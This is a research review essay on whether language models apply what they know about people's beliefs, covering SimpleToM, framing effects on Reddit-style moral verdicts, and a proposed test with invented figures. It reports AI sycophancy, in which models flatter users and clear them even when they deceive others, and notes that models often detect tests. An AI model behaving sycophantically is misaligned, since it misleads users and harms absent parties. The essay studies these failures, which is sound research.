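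In nearly every story, GPT-5 recognised that the character was unaware, but it correctly predicted what she would do in fewer than two-thirds of them and called her action reasonable in only 40%. DeepSeek-R1 did best on the question of reasonableness, with 65.8%.

One of GPT-4o's mistakes shows how this happens. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and alert animal control. When the researchers told it to think step by step, it reasoned that the neighbour would mainly be concerned about safety because the toolbox contained a dangerous snake. It assumed that the neighbour knew about the snake, although it correctly answered that the neighbour didn't when asked directly.

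Newer models don't reliably do better on SimpleToM. OpenAI's o1 scored well below o1-preview, released three months earlier, and setting o1 to reason harder added only about one point to either score. GPT-5, from August 2025, predicted behaviour no better than Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024. It would therefore be rash to guess how the leading models of late 2026 would do, and they seem to have no published scores.

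### What a score below chance means

Guessing whether Mary acted reasonably would score about 50%. Claude 3 Opus scored 9.6%, which is too low to be the result of guessing. In about nine stories out of ten, it judged a person unreasonable for failing to act on something she had no way of knowing, even though it had almost always just said that she didn't know it.

In many of the stories, models criticise the person who stands to lose. They find fault with the customer when somebody else let the crisps go mouldy or hid the flaw in the second-hand fridge. In one story, a sports therapist promotes a recovery cream to an athlete for the commission, knowing that it contains a banned substance. Models were fairly good at predicting that athletes and patients in such stories would buy the product, perhaps because safety training has made them alert to health risks. But they still tended to call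 the purchase unreasonable.

Gu and colleagues give two hypothetical examples of the harm this could do. An AI judge might convict a woman of killing her husband with contaminated carrots because it overlooks that she didn't know about the contamination. An AI assistant might know that a restaurant's burgers contain a banned hormone, assume that the athlete it works for will refuse them, and not warn him. The second example doesn't involve judging anyone, but the athlete is still harmed because the assistant didn't use what it could have inferred about his beliefs.

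The below-chance scores are strong evidence of a systematic error, but the high scores are harder to interpret. In every SimpleToM story, the character is unaware of the hidden fact, so the right answer is always "no" to the first question, about awareness, and "reasonable" to the last. A model that always answered "no" would score 100% on awareness. This may partly explain why the very small Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8% while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored only 62.1%.

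Gu and colleagues say they use only false beliefs because a correct answer about a true belief doesn't show whether the model used the belief or the facts. That is right about a single question, but true-belief questions are still useful as controls. If Mary opens the can, sees the mould and serves the crisps to a guest, a model that has learned to excuse everyone will judge this reasonable too. Attempted harm would be another useful control. If Mary wrongly believes that the crisps are mouldy and serves them out of spite, a model that judges by the facts will find nothing wrong, since the crisps are fine.

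### Whether "reasonable" is a fair question

A defender of the models might say that the question is ambiguous. Philosophers distinguish what a person ought to do given all the facts from what she ought to do given what she can know. Buying mouldy crisps is a bad idea given all the facts, and the model, like any reader of the story, has all of them. Perhaps it understands what Mary believes but is judging her purchase by all the facts rather than by what she could know.

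Gu and colleagues tried several other wordings on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B. They asked whether it was *wrong* of Mary to pay, and offered "irresponsible" as the alternative to "reasonable". No version brought any of the three models above 30%. This is good evidence against the objection, because "irresponsible" describes Mary and not just the outcome, and few people would call her irresponsible for buying a sealed can.

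However, the wordings they list could mislead a model because they describe Mary as paying for the crisps and *not* reporting the mould, or as choosing one *over* the other. In ordinary English, saying that someone chose not to report a problem suggests that she knew about it, so a model might infer that Mary had noticed the mould after all. The researchers could test this by asking only whether it was reasonable of her to pay.

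Human readers' answers help with both worries, since people, like the models, know all the facts and can take hints. Gu and colleagues collected human answers to all three questions for fifty of the stories, five from each kind of situation. People were accurate on all three, and their accuracy fell much less from the awareness question to the judgement question than the models' did. So people seem to understand "reasonable" as a question about what Mary could have known, despite the awkward phrasing.

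Fifty answers to each question are too few for a precise human score, but they are enough to rule out a human score near GPT-5's 40%. The selection of stories also favoured people somewhat, because crowdworkers had already agreed about what the characters would notice and do. They hadn't voted on what was reasonable, so this advantage matters least for the judgement question.

The objection still has some force. A model's developers may have trained it to flag risks, and "not reasonable" may be its way of saying that nobody should eat those crisps. If so, it has a bad habit of answering a question about a person with a warning about a product. But somebody who asks a model whether her sister behaved badly would get the same unfair answer, whatever the cause. (The stories at least come from a neutral narrator, whereas in real disputes a model's verdict may also depend on who is telling the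 story.)

### Reminding a model of its own answer

If models know that Mary is unaware, perhaps they only need to be reminded. Gu and colleagues put the awareness question and the model's own answer to it into the prompt before asking the other questions. They also tried a general instruction to think step by step, and a more specific one that added a request to think carefully about what each person is or isn't aware of. These are the percentages of correct judgements:

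| Help given | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 10.0 | 24.9 |
| Think step by step | 39.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 |
| Reminder of its own answer | 42.2 | 25.8 | 84.1 |
| Think about who is aware of what | 86.7 | 79.9 | 77.8 |
| Reminder and awareness instruction | 94.7 | 90.7 | 96.5 |

The reminder also raised all three models' scores for predicting behaviour to between 83% and 97%. Telling the models to play a role helped much less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 32.0% of the judgements right when told to play a partner in a law firm.

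These results suggest that the problem is largely attention. Claude 3.5 Sonnet at first blamed three-quarters of the characters, but it excused five-sixths of them after seeing a single line that it had supplied itself. That line wouldn't have helped if the model had been unable to connect ignorance with blamelessness.

Attention can't fully explain the other two models' results. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B judged Mary unreasonable more often than not, even right after a reminder that she was unaware of the mould. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did worse with the reminder, falling from 54.6% to 27.2%.

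Inattention also doesn't seem to explain one of Claude's mistakes. In the story, William has an infected spider bite on his stomach, hidden under his clothes, and a coworker invites him to a volleyball tournament. Claude followed instructions to think about awareness, but wrote that the story doesn't say whether the coworker knew about the bite, and concluded that expecting William to accept was unreasonable either way. GPT-4 was similarly reluctant to say whether Lisa knew that her friend's curtains were new. When reminded of its own earlier answer, Claude took it as given that the coworker didn't know and excused him.

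The combined help makes nearly all the answers correct, but it also comes close to telling the model what to say. Since every character in SimpleToM deserves to be excused, an instruction that only made models more lenient would produce the same improvement. The controls needed to rule this out are missing. If Claude also excused a shopper who had seen the mould, the reminder would have made it more lenient without improving its reasoning about what the shopper believed.

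### How much of the gap small models can recover

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (October 2026) asked whether models lack the ability to apply what they know about a person or have it and fail to use it. They gave three small models, of roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters, several kinds of help. One was the reminder, and another was a solved example, which for SimpleToM was a question about what someone would do in a similar situation, with the right answer. A third was to retrain a small part of the model briefly on that example and undo the change afterwards. The table gives the percentages of correct answers on SimpleToM.

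| Model | Question | No help | Reminder | Solved example | Reminder and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Behaviour | 28.9 | 63.2 | 66.0 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Judgement | 26.2 | 34.0 | 14.0 | 33.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Behaviour | 50.7 | 62.0 | 60.5 | 66.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Judgement | 74.0 | 85.4 | 45.4 | 86.4 |
| GPT-oss-20B | Behaviour | 69.6 | 74.8 | 73.4 | 77.3 |
| GPT-oss-20B | Judgement | 3.1 | 17.6 | 26.8 | 18.7 |

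Llama was initially 70.5 points worse at predicting behaviour than at recognising awareness. The reminder and retraining together recovered about 41 of those points, with most of the gain coming from the reminder. GPT-oss-20B is the most extreme case. It classified the character as unaware in every story, but without help it rated her action as reasonable only 3.1% of the time. A solved example from a different kind of situation raised this to 42.2%, its best result but still worse than guessing.

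The solved examples more than doubled Llama's score on behaviour but cut its score on judgement from 26.2% to 14.0%, and Qwen's scores moved in the same directions. If an example had taught these models to consider what a person knows before saying anything about her, both scores should have risen. More likely, they just learned how to answer the kind of question they had seen. One example could be enough, because the right prediction in SimpleToM is always what an unaware person would do. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that a bias towards one type of answer could explain some of the improvement from examples.

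They also caution that neither recovery nor persistent failure shows for certain whether the model had the knowledge all along. On DynToM, a test that follows characters' changing beliefs and feelings through five scenes, they gave three models a table of the correct mental states. The best model got only 42.2% of the questions right, with seven or eight options to choose from. Since the table supplied the states, inattention can hardly explain this.

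These scores are only a rough guide. Qwen-2.5-7B got 74.0% of the judgements right in Saxena and colleagues' test and 23.4% in Gu and colleagues' test, which used the same stories. Gu and colleagues asked the model to name an option, while Saxena and colleagues calculated which option the model rated as more probable. If this difference in method explains the fifty-point gap, a small model's verdict on Mary depends heavily on how researchers obtain it. Saxena and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings apply to larger models.

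### Predicting people and adapting to them

In SimpleToM, the model comments on Mary as an observer, and its answer has no consequences. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* that most tests have this limitation. They call the ability to predict what others will do "literal" theory of mind and the ability to respond sensibly to it "functional" theory of mind. A player who correctly predicts that her opponent in rock-paper-scissors will play rock again, and then plays scissors, has literal but not functional theory of mind.

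Psychologists rarely test predicting a partner and adapting to one separately in people, because they expect someone who predicts rock to play paper. Riemer and colleagues think researchers can't assume this consistency in language models. They found that many open-source models were good at predicting a partner but struggled to adapt, even when the partner followed an extremely simple strategy. GPT-4.1's results in the inspection game fit this pattern, since it earned much more once it was told to predict the employer's move before choosing its own.

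*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, March 2026) describes a test in which models have to act on what other players know. The model and its teammate, B, play against C and D. Everyone starts in a room where people put objects into containers and move them around, and players who leave don't see what happens next. Then the game master announces which player must name a container's contents. A right answer earns that player's team a point. Before the player answers, the model can tell someone what is in a container or ask someone, with a half-point penalty for either, or it can pass without a penalty.

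Suppose that in the game, B puts an apple in the bag and leaves, and D then replaces it with a ball. If B will have to say what is in the bag, the model should tell him about the ball. If nothing changed while he was away, the model should pass, because he will answer correctly anyway and telling him wastes half a point. Cases like the second are true-belief controls, which SimpleToM lacks.

Ackerman tested 28 models. Those from before mid-2025 mostly did no better than chance when they had to act without writing out any reasoning. He then compared the more capable models' actions with their answers to questions about the other player, still without written reasoning. The table gives average percentages for six or seven models.

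| What matters for the right move | Right answer when asked | Right move | Right move when told what each player knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the teammate knows what is in the container | 95.0 | 89.3 | 98.1 |
| Whether the teammate's belief is true or false | 99.7 | 64.3 | 97.4 |

The questions and moves in the second row cover different sets of stories, so the very large gap between them is not a fair measure of the difference between knowing and acting. Ackerman asked what the teammate believed only in stories where the belief was false, while the moves also include stories where it was true. In the first row, the questions and moves cover the same stories, and the gap is only about six points.

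Models that act without reasoning tend to tell the answerer what is in the container whether or not he needs to hear it. In one story, B watched C put an orange in the bag before leaving, and nobody touched it afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 still gave up half a point to tell B about the orange. It behaved like the car seller who gives every customer the same brake warning, whatever they already know.

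When Claude Opus 4.6 could reason before answering, it wrote that B had seen the orange go in, and it passed. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect at the whole game. Ten people also did well, though Ackerman recruited them from online groups about AI alignment and uses their results only to show that the game is playable.

The capable models' weak point is keeping track of who knows what while deciding, and either written reasoning or a list of what each player knows makes up for it. But even with the list, the seven weakest models that Ackerman could still test stayed close to chance on average, though they could nearly always answer a simple question about where the objects were. They seem to lack the further ability to choose a sensible move based on what a teammate knows.

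The best reasoning models manage this game, yet GPT-5, which also reasons before it answers, does very badly on Mary's crisps. One likely explanation is that the game's rules explicitly state that players outside the room don't know what happens inside it, and points depend on remembering this. The two sentences about Mary contain no such reminder to consider what she could see.

People who ask a model for a moral opinion don't usually prompt it to consider what the person being judged knew. Someone asking whether her brother was wrong to lend out a car with bad brakes is unlikely to ask first whether he knew about them. Even if the model fails only because it doesn't attend to his belief, it has still failed to apply it, because applying a belief means taking it into account without being told to. The psychopathic inmates had a similar limitation, since they could answer for the avatar when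 asked, but its viewpoint hardly affected their own answers. With a model, a developer can build a prompt about awareness into the product, but a standing instruction of this sort raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet only to 52.2% on judgements and left GPT-4o at 20.5%.

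## Whether models give weight to the person affected

A model can work out what the car buyer believes and take it into account without a reminder, but so can the seller who taps the service sticker. The model might still give the buyer's safety no weight, and researchers can't find that out by asking it what she believes.

### Right answers and right reasons

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. For example, a model might recommend telling a buyer about faulty brakes only because advice columns usually recommend honesty. It would then perform well without showing moral competence, because the buyer's safety had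 no bearing on its answer.

An article in UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, uses lying as an example. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent judge's verdict should therefore depend on the party but not on the day. Similarly, if a model gives weight to the buyer's interests, its answer should change when she has more to lose, but not just because someone else is telling the story. Most of the evidence concerns changes in narrator and wording, probably because researchers can test for consistency without first deciding which verdict is right.

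Another approach is to read the model's reasons. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveyed 69 evaluations and concluded that they paid too much attention to verdicts and too little to reasoning. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scores the reasoning itself, and its criteria include whether the model considers the people affected. This would catch a model that overlooks the buyer's daughter, but a model could mention her in its reasoning and then write the advertisement exactly as the seller wanted it. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) also calls for tests of whether a model can pick out what matters and notice that information is missing. That seems right, since a seller asking for help with an advertisement is unlikely to mention who will be in the back seat.

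May doesn't think current AI systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* holds that the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and recommends giving one of them a moral problem to see how it does. A thoughtful reply is good evidence of performance, but it doesn't show how the model would have replied if the same problem had been described differently.

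### The same quarrel told differently

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests how far models' verdicts depend on the way a conflict is told. The study used 2,939 posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict from their own lives and readers say whether the narrator was in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in several ways while keeping the conflict the same. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then blamed the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or gave no verdict.

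| Change to the post | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial edit, such as a different time of day | 7.5% |
| An added sentence meant to sway the judge | 10.8% |
| Retold in the first person, without the forum's conventions | 21.3% |
| Retold in the third person | 27.3% |

When the researchers repeated the original posts unchanged, the models contradicted themselves in 4% to 13% of cases, so the trivial edits had no clear effect, but the retellings did. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva infer that the models treat the narrative perspective as morally informative. However, the first-person retelling changed nearly as many verdicts as the third-person one, even though it keeps the original narrator and mainly drops the forum's language. The researchers also adapted their instructions to each format. So most of the effect probably comes from dropping the forum's format, and only about six percentage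 points from replacing "I" with "the main person".

Anyone judging both sides of a quarrel should reach the same verdict in either format, but these models often didn't. Across all the rewritten posts, 58% of the changed verdicts switched between assigning the narrator some blame and assigning none. Even consistent verdicts wouldn't have shown that a model was fair to the other party, because every version contained only the facts the narrator had chosen to include.

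The sentences meant to sway the judge had some surprising effects. In one post, the narrator tries to talk an anxious girlfriend out of a cup of Earl Grey because caffeine worsens her anxiety, and she feels judged. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three models switched to blaming the narrator, although the narrator had treated the girlfriend no worse. Over the whole set, self-justification of this kind raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points. Human readers may also distrust people who insist on their innocence, but the study did not compare the models with humans on this.

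When asked for a verdict, the models did not seem especially inclined to side with the narrator. But when the researchers gave them only the post, the share of replies that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and many replies offered sympathy and practical advice without blaming anyone. Another model sorted these free-form replies into verdicts, and human annotators agreed fairly well with one another about whether a reply blamed the narrator. Ordinary users are more likely to ask in this way than to request a verdict from a fixed list, so the other party in a real quarrel may fare worse than the verdict tests suggest.

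Reasoning models weren't much more consistent. Four of them, including DeepSeek R1 and a version of Claude that reasons at length, changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the researchers altered how the question was asked, compared with 22% to 28% for ordinary models under roughly similar changes.

Text unrelated to the people involved can also change a model's moral choices. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, gave models easy choices, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, after a short unrelated story. Unpleasant stories, such as one about a foul smell, lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would choose the decent option by about 30 points. Neutral stories had most of the same effect, and the gap between the two kinds was never more than about 9 points. None of the stories changed how badly the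 victim needed help. Llama-3.2-3B is a very small model, and people may be swayed in similar ways. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so, although critics dispute the validity of such experiments.

### Judging as one of the parties

In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) asked models who was more to blame in 131 dilemmas about relationships, on a scale from 1 (the narrator) to 5 (the others). They had chosen dilemmas on which human judges disagreed and for each of which the human ratings averaged 3. They then told the models to imagine being the narrator or the narrator's opponent, which retelling a post in the third person doesn't require.

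| Position given to the model | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Outside observer | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| The narrator | 3.30 | 3.83 |
| The narrator's opponent | 1.82 | 2.28 |

Both models shifted the blame onto whichever party they weren't playing. Each model's scores in the two roles differed by about 1.5 points on a scale that spans four points. Some of Llama's shifts may be partly accidental, because reversing the order of the two options moved its score as an observer from 2.71 to 3.05, nearly as much as casting it as the opponent did.

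This result suggests that the models can work out how a dispute looks to each party, which ideal role-taking requires. It does not show that they are unfair, because an actor who plays the opponent well should sound like the opponent. People given the same instruction might shift just as much, but Liu and colleagues had no human data for this comparison. Ideal role-taking also requires the reasoner to ask which claims would still hold if the parties changed places, and nobody asked these models to do that. A follow-up study could have a model judge the dispute from both positions and then give one verdict of its own. If that verdict still favoured whichever party the model had played last, the model would have imagined both positions without weighing them fairly.

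### Siding with whoever asks

A model can take a user's side without being told to. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them more than it should. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) study a form they call social sycophancy, in which the model protects the user's self-image.

In one example from Cheng and colleagues, a user asks whether it was wrong to pretend to be broke and unemployed when talking to their girlfriend of two years. GPT-4o replied that it wasn't, because the user seemed to genuinely want to understand the relationship without money being a factor. The girlfriend has the kind of false belief used in false-belief tests, and GPT-4o would very probably have described it correctly if asked. But the quoted reply considers only the user's motives.

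Language models side with the user more often than people do. On about 3,000 requests for advice, 72% of the models' replies validated the user's feelings or viewpoint, compared with 22% of human replies. The models accepted the user's framing in 88% of cases, compared with 60% for people. In a related study of eleven models, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that the models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone.

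These figures depend on GPT-4o to score the replies, and its scoring may be too harsh. In a later check by other researchers, two human annotators who agreed with each other found that about 30% of a sample of replies accepted the user's framing, while GPT-4o counted 52%. A reply can also comfort users without taking their side. Under the scoring instructions in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), a reply doesn't count as clearing users if it tells them that their disappointment is understandable but that they shouldn't do what they are planning.

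Cheng and colleagues' best evidence about absent people comes from a different test that needs no scorer. They took 1,591 conflicts in which forum readers had sided with the narrator, and GPT-4o rewrote each one as the other party might tell it. The models then answered only whether the narrator was in the wrong. In one pair, a daughter refuses to help her mother, who has told her that she knows nothing. Gemini cleared the daughter and blamed the mother in both versions, while GPT-4o cleared whichever of them was narrating.

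On average, the eleven models, which included GPT-5, cleared both parties in 48% of the pairs. Asking from each side helps separate sycophancy from unusual moral views. A model that thinks daughters should always obey their mothers would disagree with the forum, but it would side with the mother in both versions. A model that clears whoever is asking gives the absent person's complaint too little weight to affect the answer.

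That interpretation has weaknesses. The models could not answer that neither party was in the wrong, so a model that tends not to blame anyone would also clear both. A model that cleared 69% of narrators at random would clear both parties in about 48% of the pairs (0.69 × 0.69) without favouring the user over the other party. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by asking the model about the person who isn't telling the story, whom a lenient model would also clear.

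Another problem is that rewriting a story from the other person's side can change its details. In one pair, a fifteen-year-old is angry with a mother who went for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner. In the mother's version, the evening is a much-needed night out with coworkers. A careful reader might reasonably judge her more kindly in the second version because it describes the evening differently. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week student project, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate by 13 points, so the lost details account for only part of it. Wang also reports a rate of 49% for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and 66% for DeepSeek V3, which suggests that reasoning may help.

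The human comparison is also weaker here. Cheng and colleagues say that people would endorse only one side of each conflict, whatever their moral views, but this seems to be an assumption. If two people each read a different side's account, both might well judge the narrator not at fault. Forum readers also judge most posters not at fault, though perhaps because many posters did nothing wrong.

### Newer models and the apps people use

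Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the two-sided test on four newer models in spring 2026, using 1,000 of the pairs. They tested each model through its developer interface and again through the company's consumer app. The table shows how often each model cleared both parties.

| Model | Developer interface | Consumer app |
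|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Three of the four did far better through the developer interface than the earlier models, which averaged 48%. In the apps, however, all three cleared both parties much more often, ChatGPT-5.3 more than twice as often. Chance can't explain the difference, because the researchers put every story to the apps three times and 91% of the pairs got the same classification each time.

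The hidden instructions that companies add to their apps, often to make conversations warmer, might explain the increase. Klem and Peters couldn't see those instructions, so they couldn't test this. They also suggest that DeepSeek's app may be more consistent because Chinese culture places more emphasis on social harmony. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because DeepSeek also supplies the developer interface, where the model cleared both parties in 82% of the pairs.

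Whatever the cause, the weight a model gives to an absent person varies with how the model is accessed. A model might judge the mother who went to the sports bar fairly in a laboratory test but less fairly when her child uses the consumer app. Most published tests use the developer interface, so they may well make the consumer products look fairer than they are.

### What a model says it would do

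Most of these tests ask the model to judge what somebody else has done. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compares these judgements with what a model says about its own choices. In each scenario, someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crimes range from minor to critical. An assault, for example, might be a shove in a hallway or a beating that puts the victim in hospital. Six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered three questions in separate prompts: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and "Do you report it in that situation?"

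The models nearly always said that reporting was right, with a median rate above 90% for every model. They expected people to report much less often, especially when the culprit was a friend or relative. For instance, when a witness's best friend was burgling a house, o3-mini said that it was right to report him because burglary can harm others, but that people wouldn't, out of loyalty. The models' answers about what they would do themselves were closer to their answers about what was right than to their predictions about people.

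The models predict that loyalty will influence people but leave it out of their own decisions. The researchers see this as a worrying inconsistency, but it isn't inconsistent to expect people to do one thing and choose another. An honest seller, for example, may expect most sellers to keep quiet about a leak and still mention it. The models' high standard might even be good for the victims.

The better evidence that models give weight to the victim is that they said "yes" to reporting more often as the crimes became more serious and harmed the victim more. But a beating is both a more serious offence and a worse injury than a shove, so the models might have been responding to the law and not to the injury. A useful variation would keep the offence the same and change only how badly it affected the victim.

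A person who says "I would report my brother" is predicting a painful choice, but a model that gives the same answer has no brother or best friend to lose. That may be why models' stated choices resemble their moral judgements so closely. Stated choices are also only text, and Shaw and colleagues cite several studies that found a gap between the values models state and those reflected in their actions. Models also often detect that they are being tested, and a dilemma followed by an instruction to answer "Yes" or "No" must be easy to identify as a test.

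### A test that would separate representing from weighing

The studies by Cheng and colleagues and by Klem and Peters vary who tells the story, and the whistleblowing study varies the harm. None tests what the model understands about the affected person's beliefs, and none requires the model to give something up to help that person. A better test would combine all four features and measure what the model does.

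Suppose a model handles messages for a website that sells used cars. The file on one sale contains a mechanic's note about a leaking brake line and a message from the buyer showing that she thinks the brakes are sound. The model has to send her one of two messages. Both confirm when she can collect the car, but only one mentions the leak. The researchers would vary the following:

- The teller: the seller, the buyer's brother or a mechanic with no stake in the sale summarises the file, always with the same facts.
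- The cost of helping: mentioning the leak loses the seller £50 or £2,000, and in some runs it also counts against a sales target that the model has to meet.
- The harm: the leak is in the brake line or in the pipe to the windscreen washers.
- The buyer's knowledge: she has or hasn't already seen the mechanic's note.

The researchers would use separate sessions to ask the model what the buyer believes, because the SimpleToM experiments showed that reminding a model of someone's ignorance can change how it treats them. The main analysis would include only stories in which the model always describes the buyer's belief correctly, whoever tells the story. Any remaining differences in the model's choices would then be unlikely to come from a failure to understand what she thinks.

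The table gives invented figures for how often each of four models mentions the leak in the brake line. All four describe the buyer's belief perfectly.

| Model | Seller tells, £50 cost | Seller tells, £2,000 cost | Brother tells, £2,000 cost | Seller tells, £50 cost, buyer already knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the buyer no weight | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Warns every buyer by rote | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
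| Sides with the teller | 40% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Gives the buyer's safety weight | 97% | 90% | 90% | 10% |

A test with only one teller and one price might not distinguish a model that warns by rote from one that gives weight to the buyer's safety. The small drop from 97% to 90% isn't necessarily a fault, because the seller's money also matters. If the leak were only in the washer pipe, a much larger drop would be reasonable.

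With enough trials, researchers could estimate how much weight each factor carries from a standard statistical model:

log-odds of a warning = *a* + *b* × harm − *c* × cost − *t* × (1 if the seller tells the story, otherwise 0)

Suppose they measure the cost in hundreds of pounds and find that *b* is 0.8, *c* is 0.2 and *t* is 1.5. Dividing *b* by *c* gives 4, so each extra unit of harm that the buyer would avoid offsets an extra £400 of cost to the seller. Dividing *t* by *c* gives 7.5, so hearing the story from the seller reduces the chance of a warning as much as an extra £750 of cost would. An impartial model would have a *t* of zero. The method shows whether the model gives any weight to the buyer's safety and whether it gives less when the seller tells the story. How large *b* ought to be is a moral question that the method doesn't settle.

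Researchers should make the sale one task among many in a realistic inbox, so that the model is less likely to detect the test. They should run the test in consumer products as well as developer interfaces, and give the same inbox to people who earn a commission on each sale. They might side with the seller too, and if their bias was also worth about £750, the model would be no more biased than the staff it might replace.
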